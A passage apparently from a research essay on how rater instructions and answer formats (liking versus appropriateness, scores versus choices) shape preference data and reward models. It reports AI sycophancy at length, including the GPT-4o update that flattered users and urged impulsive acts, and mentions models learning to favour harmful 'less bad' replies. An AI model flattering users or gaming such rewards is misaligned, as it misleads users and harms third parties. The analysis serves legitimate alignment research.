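| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Descriptive | Descriptive (a factual question) |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | Prescriptive | Descriptive (a factual question) |
| Is this dog large? (no pet code) | Neither: no guideline, and no request for a personal view | Descriptive (a factual question) |
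| Does this dog break the pet code? (code supplied) | Prescriptive in aim, though the code is short | Normative |

The left-hand entries for the two dog questions come from applying Röttger and colleagues' definitions, since their paper doesn't discuss the pet code. Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" to mean "in the labeller's own view", while the other team uses it to mean "about features rather than violations", so a dataset can be descriptive in one sense and not in the other.

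There is little difference between meeting the criteria for hate speech and breaking a rule against hate speech. But if the benefit-of-the-doubt account is right, labellers given identical guidelines should judge fewer posts to be violations than to be hateful, a comparison neither team ran.

### Evidence from labels on AI outputs

Nobody appears to have repeated the pet-code experiment with AI responses, but several studies from 2026 are relevant to parts of it. The closest parallel is a study of AI judges, which are models that developers use in place of human raters. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI judges on 500 exchanges between users and assistants, using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges considered each exchange under one rule at a time and then under all 57 together.

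In one exchange, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the assistant called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled this a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but found no violation when given all the rules together. Such mismatches occurred in roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges when the labeller was given two rules together, and in 40% to 80% when it was given all 57.

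The increase is partly arithmetic. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of exchanges under each rule, independently, will flag 44% of them under at least one of 57 rules. But this doesn't explain why verdicts on individual rules changed. Depending on the judge, verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules differed significantly when the rules were presented together, and nearly all the shifts were toward leniency. Both of Liao and colleagues' questions are normative, so this isn't a replication, but it shows the same danger in assembling a verdict from separate answers. They trained one judge's whole-set verdicts to match its separate ones, but they don't assume that either set is right and note that a developer could equally well do the opposite.

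Some researchers still recommend asking smaller questions when verdicts are unreliable. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human labellers judged whether AI agents had complied with a policy. Their raw agreement was between 0.65 and 0.74, and their labels converged only after the researchers narrowed the criterion to outcomes. The paper recommends turning each clause of the policy into a check on individual events. That would make the labels easier to reproduce, but Balagopalan and colleagues' evidence suggests that the combined checks may be harsher than a person's overall verdict.

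Whether splitting a judgment into parts improves it seems to depend on the standard for a good answer. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked AI judges whether answers matched a reference text. When a good answer had to be complete, judges that checked the answer claim by claim did worse than judges that considered it whole, because a list of an answer's claims doesn't show what the answer left out. On one such dataset, the judges that did best split up the reference text instead of the answer. On 60 items that Zhang labelled by a looser standard, checking the answer claim by claim did slightly better than judging it whole.

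Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that a normative judgment can't be neatly split into facts and a rule. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, offer some evidence for a weaker conclusion. They used AI models to record factual features of AI responses, such as whether a weapon was mentioned, but not whether the mention was harmful. They fitted simple rules that predicted safety verdicts from these features. The rules matched 91% of the original human labels in a dataset about drugs and weapons, and 77% in a broader one, where they missed 38% of the unsafe responses.

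Oesterling and colleagues learned their rules from verdicts, whereas Balagopalan and colleagues fixed the pet code's if-then rule in advance. A learned rule can allow for labellers' reluctance to find a violation, for example by requiring two features where the official code requires one. A company that already has factual labels might be able to keep them if it collects enough verdicts to learn how people reach a verdict from the facts.

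The company also has to check that labellers judged the same thing before it compares their verdicts. Oesterling and colleagues examined 350 conversations that 123 people had rated for the safety of the AI system's reply. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked safe replies as unsafe when the user had written something harmful, apparently because they were judging the whole conversation. Others objected when the AI system changed the subject instead of refusing. They had found a gap in the policy, which didn't specify whether changing the subject was good enough.

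People can also agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. In *NORA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), annotators watched first-person videos and recorded the visible facts, the reasons those facts gave, and then the reasonable next actions. On 20 clips that two people annotated independently, agreement was 0.82 for facts and 0.91 for reasons but only 0.61 for the final choice of action. Under the pet code, no such choice remains once someone has called the dog large. Agreeing on the facts will often not settle how an assistant should reply, because most such questions still leave a choice.

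Normative questions can also produce harsher answers than descriptive ones. For *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), researchers showed AI models home surveillance videos and asked whether a crime was happening and whether somebody should call the police. In an example reproduced in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), GPT-4 answered that a person reading papers by a front door was not committing a crime, but then that the police should be called. These were older models, and a resident may have good reason to call before she is sure of a crime. The threshold formula can account for this, because the threshold falls below 0.5 if missing a burglary is worse than calling unnecessarily.

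AI judges can also be stricter than people when both answer the same normative question. In a check for *The Culture Within* (2026), human annotators said that 59% of AI responses fitted a documented cultural norm, while two AI judges put the figure at about 49%. The check covered only 65 responses and three annotators. If the difference holds more widely, a company that replaces human raters with AI judges may get stricter labels.

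### What carries over to liking

None of these studies compared what people like with what they judge appropriate. Röttger and colleagues came closest with their first question, which asked for a personal feeling, but a person can feel that a joke is hateful and still enjoy it. We therefore can't use these experiments to predict how often Daniel's two answers will differ, or in which direction.

There is also less reason to expect those two answers to match. The gap in the pet code answers was surprising because a large dog breaks the code by definition. No such rule makes a response appropriate if Daniel likes it. If answers diverge even when the questions are logically linked, a developer can hardly assume that answers about liking will serve as answers about appropriateness.

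Balagopalan and colleagues want anyone who publishes a dataset or model to disclose the prompts behind its labels, and they advise users to test a model on normative labels from the setting where they will use it. The same test would work for a reward model trained on answers to "Which do you like?" The company could ask raters which response an assistant should give for a few hundred new pairs, and check how often the reward model scores the chosen response higher. If the model consistently gives higher scores to praise that the raters rejected, collecting more answers to "Which do you like?" won't correct it.

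## What people like and what they judge appropriate in AI behaviour

Surveys about driverless cars provide the clearest evidence that the same people can prefer one behaviour and judge another appropriate. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents about a car that must kill either its passenger or people on the road. The paper calls a car utilitarian if it minimises deaths, even by killing its passenger, and self-protective if it saves its passenger however many other people die.

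In a survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also placed the most moral way to program such cars on a scale from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. Another survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians. 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

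The researchers then asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, in some cases a family member. Even with a relative in the car, respondents on average rated the morality of the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale. But when they rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each car, the median was 50 for the self-protective car and 19 for the utilitarian car that would kill them and their relative.

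Another 267 people divided 100 points among algorithms three times, according to how moral each was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. An algorithm that killed the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for purchase. An algorithm that saved the ten by swerving into a single pedestrian scored well on all three, including likelihood of purchase.

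### Why the car owners are not irrational

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone has a reason to free-ride on other people's restraint. A small invented example shows how it works. In a town of 1,000 people, everyone owns a driverless car and also walks. Over its lifetime, each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to kill either its owner or ten of her neighbours. A resident's risk of dying in this way depends on her own car and on everyone else's:

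| | Other cars are utilitarian | Other cars are self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| Her car is utilitarian | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Her car is self-protective | 0% | 1% |

If all the cars in a town are utilitarian, each resident's risk of death is 0.1%, compared with 1% if all are self-protective. But whatever her neighbours drive, a resident lowers her own risk by 0.1 percentage points if she buys a self-protective car, and her neighbours bear the extra deaths. She can therefore correctly believe that utilitarian cars are better for the town and that a self-protective car is better for her. Buying one would not be an error of reasoning, though we might call her selfish for it.

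The usual solution is a law that binds everybody, but average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. This is hard to explain by self-interest, because in the imaginary town the law would cut everyone's risk from 1% to 0.1%. The surveys don't show whether respondents thought they could refuse the regulated car and keep driving themselves, distrusted the government with the decision, or had some other reason. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that a law could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of cars that prevent most accidents.

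These were stated intentions about a product nobody could yet buy, and *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. The exact purchase figures may change, but the difference between the two answers is more reliable because it appeared in several study designs, including two in which the same people gave both answers.

### Experiments with flattering assistants

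Flattery pleases the user now, but its harm comes later or falls on somebody else. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites that work as evidence that people comparing responses can favour one that agrees with the user even when it isn't more truthful.

More recently, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how flattery affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit forum had judged in the wrong in a dispute, such as a quarrel over housework, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either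 endorsed or condemned what they had done.

Participants rated the quality of the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher, trusted the affirming systems more and were more inclined to use them again. Affirmation also led them to rate themselves more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. Their willingness to apologise or make amends fell by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had read affirming replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

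The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm than the real ones, because no outsider had judged the real ones and a participant who felt vindicated may have been right. The comparison is also stark. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and many people would prefer almost any other response. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

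*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic system was picked by 54.6%. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but weren't especially likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging system were more likely to say that it gave objective advice.

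Naveed and Fain's results suggest that an ordinary assistant may already flatter about as much as people want. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one told to be gently agreeable, one told to agree almost always, and one given no extra instructions. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. In a second study, 198 people asked for feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Neither agreeable version scored significantly better than the one with no extra instructions.

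In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly pressed each version to abandon its answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the plain version and 8.7% for the version told to agree almost always. Naveed and Fain contrast the accuracy-first version's low ratings with an earlier international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more than any other value they wanted from AI. But different people answered that survey, and the participants who gave the ratings never saw the factual test. They discussed topics such as a four-day working week, which have no single correct answer, so they may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner without favouring false answers.

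### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI once released a model largely because users liked it, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

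OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Small changes in the weights of such a mixture can reverse the result. The novelist's flattering response A led by about 1 point when raters said which response they liked, but trailed by 0.85 when they said which one an assistant should give. With an invented weight of 40% on liking, A's combined gap is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.85 = −0.11, and training favours frankness. At 50%, the gap is +0.08, and training favours flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent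 data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no pre-launch test measured it. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers and later called this "the wrong call".

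OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a preference, but users form it after seeing the results of the advice. In a fuller account, OpenAI went further and promised to block launches over a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

### How far preference data rewards agreement

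Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, found that the link between raters' preferences and flattery by models is weaker than one might expect. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or resistance, so an assistant that confirms a correct sum is not being sycophantic.

The researchers used an AI grader to label users' claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and to score how strongly each response agreed, from 0 to 6. They applied the grader to three public collections of human choices. The table gives each collection's margin, which is the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable response minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

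| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers picking the more helpful response, as if the request were theirs | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public voting on replies to their own requests | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a study of diverse values | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

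In all three collections the most common result was a tie in agreeableness, and much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that deserved it. The exception was the +23.4 preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena when people voted on answers to their own dubious moral claims. Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly the other way on such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters may pick what they personally like, while the other annotators judge by their values. We would expect this difference if people answer differently when asked what they like and what they judge appropriate, but the collections also differ in their requests, models and people.

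A weak preference in the data can still matter. If the data includes many users who were right and were told so, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, and training can exaggerate a small difference in score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on the human choices, so they can't say how much flattery such training would produce.

Researchers trained a small model on scores from AI judges. They picked 20 attractive values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another model write a scoring guide for each. The guide for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate" the user's views. After training, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the guides favoured these values and 36.9% when they favoured the opposite. The difference is modest, but it shows that judgments too can reward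 flattery if whoever writes the standard confuses kindness with agreement.

Models can become more sycophantic without further training. When researchers put a short profile of the user directly before her message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Even if a company collected perfect ratings, its assistant could still defer to users it has been told about.

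### What else wins votes

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, looked for other qualities that people reward. They took 5,240 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with two responses and a user's vote, and had GPT-4-Turbo rate every response on 29 properties, such as friendliness, length and number of errors. They then fitted this formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉))]

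Each φ is +1 if response A has more of a property, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight voters give that property. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score gap broken into parts. If A has more of one property and the two responses are otherwise equal, the formula gives the chance that A wins, and 50% means voters don't care about that property.

A response with fewer severe errors than its rival had a 63% chance of winning. The chance was 52% for fewer moderate errors and 49% for fewer minor ones, so voters were close to indifferent to both. They disliked responses that admitted limits, especially in conversation and when the request was unsafe. When users had expressed an opinion, voters favoured support for that opinion more than any other property.

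With GPT-4-Turbo as the voter, a response with fewer severe errors won 76% of the time. The comparison with human voters is somewhat unfair to them, because GPT-4-Turbo was also used to determine what counted as an error. A person who disagreed with its labels, or who had information it lacked, would look tolerant of mistakes. Users may also vote against admitted limits partly because they dislike refusals. "I can't help with that" admits a limit, and a user who wanted help has an ordinary reason to vote for the other response.

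### Self-interest, surface features and lack of knowledge

People can like an inappropriate response because it benefits them, because its style appeals to them, or because they can't tell what is wrong with it. Developers should distinguish these causes because each would need a different remedy.

Self-interest explains why what people want from driverless cars differs from what they judge appropriate. An owner who wants her car to protect her understands the situation, and more information wouldn't change her mind. Praise is a similar case if Daniel likes response A while knowing that it is too kind. To learn which response is judged appropriate, the company has to ask him that instead of which one he likes, or ask someone with no stake in the matter.

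Surface features include length, layout, warmth and a confident tone. Li and colleagues found that length and good formatting were among the three properties that voters liked most in responses to requests for advice. They also tried to win votes by telling models to display a judge's three favourite properties. This raised GPT-4-Turbo's win rate from 50% to 82% when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, but left it at 50% with human judges. The human test covered only 80 requests, and two of the researchers did the judging, so it provides little evidence about hurried raters.

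Warmth doesn't seem to explain why people liked being told they were right. In one of the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from the verdict, so some participants read a friendly reply saying they were in the wrong and others read a machine-like reply saying they were in the right. A friendly tone made no significant difference to ratings of quality.

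The remaining cause is lack of time or knowledge. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes novices who worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic. Most noticed no difference in how the chatbots responded. One chatbot correctly diagnosed overfitting (when a model fits its training examples too closely), but a participant didn't recognise that the diagnosis was right. She still believed the problem lay elsewhere and rated the chatbot as unreliable, which the researchers classify as under-reliance.

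People detect flattery easily under other conditions. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated how sycophantic chatbots were in personal and moral conversations, and the average ratings of the high- and low-sycophancy versions differed by more than two standard deviations. Unlike the novices, these participants were asked directly about sycophancy and needed no technical knowledge to recognise it. Even in personal matters, though, people may not notice flattery if nobody asks about it. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the affirming chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

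If Daniel doesn't know that agents lose patience on page two, he may say both that he likes A and that an assistant should give it. Asking raters what is appropriate instead of what they like therefore helps mainly with self-interest, since a confident tone or a hidden error can mislead them as easily on either question. To find out why raters like A, a company could tell some of them what the agents think, show others the same content in plain prose, and ask a third group to judge on behalf of a stranger. If the raters who learn what the agents think switch to B, they had liked A because of a mistake.

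### The case for trusting what people like

Judgments of what is appropriate have so far had a better reputation than reports of what people like, but they may not deserve it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. A rater who says that an assistant should be frank with the novelist won't have to read the criticism, and doesn't know that she has had thirty rejections and will give up writing if she is criticised once more.

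People's judgments about other people's technology can require no sacrifice from them, and can be self-serving. The car survey respondents approved of utilitarian cars for other people, which required them to give up nothing and would have made them safer as pedestrians. In the table for the imaginary town, a resident gains far more from her neighbours' utilitarian cars than she loses by giving up her own self-protective one. So we can't assume that people answer "what should cars do?" from conscience and "what would you buy?" from greed.

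The standards in the sycophancy experiments are also open to question. Cheng and colleagues treat less willingness to apologise as a harm, but someone whose partner bullies her may have apologised too often already. They acknowledge that Reddit's verdicts may reflect the norms of a particular population. When Naveed and Fain had a model grade the finished emails, they found no significant difference in quality between those written with the agreeable versions of the assistant, which people liked, and those written with the accuracy-first one. With roughly 50 people per version, though, the study could have missed a small difference.

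Some users say they benefit from validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what ChatGPT users had written about the chatbot's sycophancy. Some valued it as an accessible source of something like therapy, and some defended its affirmation by citing principles of psychotherapy. Others wrote that praise from a system that praises everything is worthless. Some lost motivation and began to doubt their own work after realising that their confidence rested on flattery.

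The users who felt let down had liked the praise because they thought it was an honest assessment, and they stopped liking it when they learned it wasn't. The charge of paternalism is weak in such cases because these users wanted honest feedback. It is much stronger when the novelist knowingly asks for encouragement and a rater thinks she should get criticism instead, because granting her request doesn't deceive her.

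A user's liking for a response is good evidence that it was useful when she can see the result before rating it and the consequences fall on her. If she asks for a formula and her spreadsheet then works, her thumbs-up is strong evidence that the formula was useful. OpenAI still regards a thumbs-down as a usually reliable sign that something went wrong. A rating given seconds after relationship advice is much weaker evidence, because the user doesn't yet know how the advice will turn out, and her partner, who is also affected, can't rate it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so the user had little chance to consider it.

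### Where the two answers agree

For many requests, a company would get the same result whether it asked people what they like or what they judge appropriate. Li and colleagues found that in most kinds of conversation, human voters and GPT-4-Turbo both favoured responses that had fewer severe errors and met the user's explicit requirements. In creative writing and everyday tasks, the three properties both favoured most were avoiding severe errors, meeting the requirements and being original. An appropriate response to such a request would normally have all three.

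What people like and what they judge appropriate also coincide when an AI agrees with a user who is right, and such agreement accounts for much of the preference for agreeable responses in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data. The two coincide even in the car surveys when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. Most respondents did not think the car should kill its passenger in that case, so the car they judged acceptable was also the one they would rather own.

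## Rater instructions and answer formats

Before Daniel compares two responses, the company gives him instructions and a form, and it learns only what the form lets him record. The instructions assign him one or more roles. He may answer as the user who made the request, guess what an absent user wanted, or apply a policy. As the user, he can report his own preference. In the other two roles he is making a judgment, because he can be wrong about what the user wanted or what the policy requires.

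### The rater's role in documented projects

In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, with the help of about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reproduces parts of the instructions OpenAI gave them. The contractors ranked responses to requests that mostly came from OpenAI's customers, so they had to infer what a stranger wanted. They skipped requests that were too unclear. OpenAI acknowledged that a contractor might misread a user's intention.

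For InstructGPT's training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final tests, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". OpenAI used these different standards while it put off deciding when a model should refuse a user.

Under the instructions for the final tests, a contractor should rank a more helpful response above a more truthful and harmless one only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about high-stakes matters such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, he should ask himself "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help. Within one task, he therefore guesses a stranger's wishes, applies OpenAI's policy on trade-offs, and uses his own wishes when the policy gives no clear answer.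 The resulting rankings are mostly judgments, but on the hardest cases they may be preferences, and the rankings don't show which cases those were.

Contractors also scored each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant. OpenAI had earlier asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because contractors had to speculate about how a customer would use the response. The yes-or-no answers are explicit judgments of appropriateness, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings.

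Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used data from crowdworkers who wrote their own requests. At each turn they saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. They were real users of a kind, although people paid to make requests may not need the help they ask for. Anthropic largely let them decide what "helpful" meant, though it did tell them that lying isn't helpful. Choosing the more helpful reply is a judgment in form, but the standard was very loose. Anthropic didn't expect workers to check many facts, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

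To collect data on harmlessness, Anthropic asked workers to try to provoke harmful replies and pick the more harmful of two. The company treated the other reply as the better one. These choices are also judgments, and the workers made them without a definition of harm. In early versions, workers had to provoke harmful replies but then pick the less harmful one, which confused some of them.

Under the new arrangement, every conversation continued from the worse reply, so beyond the first turn the models never learned how to answer dangerous requests skilfully, for example by explaining the danger and trying to talk the user out of it. Many early models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

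Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time, while OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's more detailed instructions may explain part of the difference. But the figures come from different people judging different responses, and a second group of contractors, whom OpenAI hired without its screening test, agreed with one another 77% of the time.

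Some projects from 2025 and 2026 use AI models as judges. In OpenAI's collective alignment study, members of the public gave their own views and a model acted as referee. Liao and colleagues also tested AI judges in the referee role. *Focal Reward* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics (lists of scoring criteria), uses existing datasets and AI judges, with no human raters of its own.

When an AI judge applies a policy, people contribute their judgments earlier, by writing the policy or the rubric. The developer saves money but may lose a check on the policy. In Oesterling and colleagues' study, for example, human raters exposed a gap in a safety policy.

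### Choices and scores

A rater can pick the better of two responses or score each one. Scores seem to contain more information, since a company can derive a choice from two scores but not the reverse. If both formats measured the same thing, the choices derived from scores would match the choices raters make directly.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether scores and direct comparisons give the same preferences, using responses from a small language model. Human annotators scored responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared them in pairs, with "equal" as a third option. In 500 comparisons, the choices derived from scores differed from the direct choices about 59% of the time. When GPT-3.5-Turbo did the same two tasks for 42,000 comparisons, the two sets of choices differed 58% of the time.

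Ties account for most of this disagreement. In 45% of the human comparisons, one format gave a winner and the other a tie, which happens easily on a seven-point scale when two decent responses both get a 5. The formats gave opposite winners in 14% of comparisons, or about a third of the 41.5% in which both produced a winner.

Changing the answer format produced roughly as much disagreement as changing the person. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point whenever only one side said "equal". By the same method, direct choices and choices derived from scores agreed 63% of the time (40.6% exact matches plus half of the 45% where only one was "equal").

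In some cases, people seem to have looked for different things depending on whether they compared responses or scored them separately. For one pair, people who compared the responses picked the denser one and found the other dull, while people who scored them separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people use both formats. They took 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data and recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course. At different times, each annotator scored responses from 1 to 5 and chose between A, B and no preference. The same person's two answers matched exactly 60% of the time. The figure rises to 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice, and the remaining 12% or so were reversals.

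Developers often favour comparisons because they believe comparisons yield more reliable data. The annotators agreed with each other about as often when they chose directly (59% of the time) as when their choices were derived from scores (54%). Most pairs that sharply divided them in one format did not do so in the other.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. That is plausible, but no annotator repeated a format, so some of the mismatches could come from people changing their minds between sessions. The researchers also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so an annotator could have scored individual responses by how well they did the job, then picked the one he liked when comparing two.

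The format also affects which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. Human judges then compared the picks with a reference model's answers. When the judges chose directly between responses, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, against 39.2% for the score-trained model's picks and 33.9% for responses picked at random. When the judges gave scores instead, the two reward models were nearly level. The choice-trained model beat random picking by 4.3 points and the score-trained model beat it by 5. A company that trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate how much it has improved its assistant.

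### When neither response is acceptable

Suppose a man tells an assistant that his ex-girlfriend has moved away and blocked his number, and asks how to find her new address. Response C explains how to trick her employer into revealing it. Response D lists websites that sell people's addresses. Both break a rule against helping people find someone who is avoiding them. The company asks 100 raters which response is better, and 95 choose D because it is less bad.

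The Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of ln(95/5), or 2.94, between the two scores. If they average zero, D gets +1.47 and C gets −1.47. The gap was only 0.85 when 70 of 100 raters said that an assistant should give the novelist the frank response, so the frank response gets +0.42 with the same centring. D therefore gets a higher reward for helping a stalker than the frank response gets for honest help with a chapter, even if every rater thought D was unacceptable.

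The comparison with the novelist depends on the centring, because the formula fixes only the gap between the two scores in each pair. Scores of 11.47 and 8.53 also predict that 95% of raters will choose D, and so do −8.53 and −11.47. Hiring more raters wouldn't show which pair of scores is right, because people would make the same choices if D were excellent and C only good.

The error matters once the assistant can produce something else, such as a refusal. If raters never compared a refusal with D, the reward model estimates the refusal's score from other requests, where raters may have preferred helpful answers to refusals. If that estimate is 0 and the assistant starts out equally likely to refuse or to give D, training with β at 1 makes D more than four times as likely as the refusal. If the company had shown raters the refusal and 90 of 100 had chosen it over D, the refusal would have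 scored 2.2 points above D and become nine times as likely as D.

Letting raters mark a tie doesn't let them report that both responses are unacceptable. "Equal" in Bansal and colleagues' study and "None" in Dsouza and Kovatchev's both mean that the rater has no preference, but a rater who finds both responses unacceptable may still think one is worse. Developers have also tended to discard ties. OpenAI encouraged its contractors to mark them but, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, dropped them when it trained the reward model. OpenAI also shifted all the model's scores so that example answers written by contractors averaged zero, but applying the same shift to every score doesn't show whether raters found any particular response acceptable.

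A company could ask separately whether each response is acceptable, and treat the borderline of acceptability as an imaginary response with a score of 0:

P(D is acceptable) = 1 / [1 + exp(−r(D))]

If 3 of 100 raters accept D, r(D) is ln(3/97), or −3.48. C is still 2.94 points lower, at −6.42, so the model predicts that 95% of raters will choose D over C. But both scores are now far below zero, and the company can train the assistant to refuse when no answer it could give scores above zero. This assumes that raters apply roughly the same standard for accepting an answer, which the company would have to check.

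Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, measured how often Anthropic's attackers had faced such a choice. They read about 4,200 replies that counted as the more harmless of a pair. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. In 44.5% the assistant had failed to give a proper reply, for example by repeating the question or producing a string of symbols. The other 43.7% were harmful and had been chosen only because the alternative was worse. Developers have used the full dataset to train more than 200 models, which could learn from it to treat gibberish as a good harmless reply.

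The researchers judged the replies themselves, and these figures depend on their strict definition of "acceptable". They counted a request for more information as a failure, even though some of the supposed attacks were innocent questions, such as what to write in alphabet soup. The models that wrote the replies were also much weaker than current ones, so newer datasets probably contain fewer pairs in which neither reply is acceptable.

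Raters can also write the answer they wanted. For HyperCLOVA X, a family of models from the South Korean company Naver, annotators attacked several models at once and gave each reply a harmlessness score and an overall score. If no reply earned a perfect score, the annotator wrote a safe, helpful and correct one, according to *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024). The assistant was trained on this answer, but the reward model still learned from pairs of the models' own replies, so the preferred reply in a pair could still be harmful.

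### First-person wording and confident responses

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, told raters to imagine that they were the chatbot's user and asked "how happy would you personally be to receive each of the responses?" A sincere answer is a preference. If raters were instead asked the impartial question of how good each response is for whoever sent the request, they would have to make a judgment.

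Hosking and colleagues didn't test the impartial version, and the two studies of choices and scores didn't vary this wording. The closest evidence is Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hateful posts, where impersonal wording alone didn't produce agreement. Replacing "you" with "the user" probably changes little unless the instructions also specify what standard to apply.

Some influences affect judgments as well as preferences. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously or authoritatively. They told crowdworkers to look up facts and mark any response that contained an error, then checked 300 responses themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

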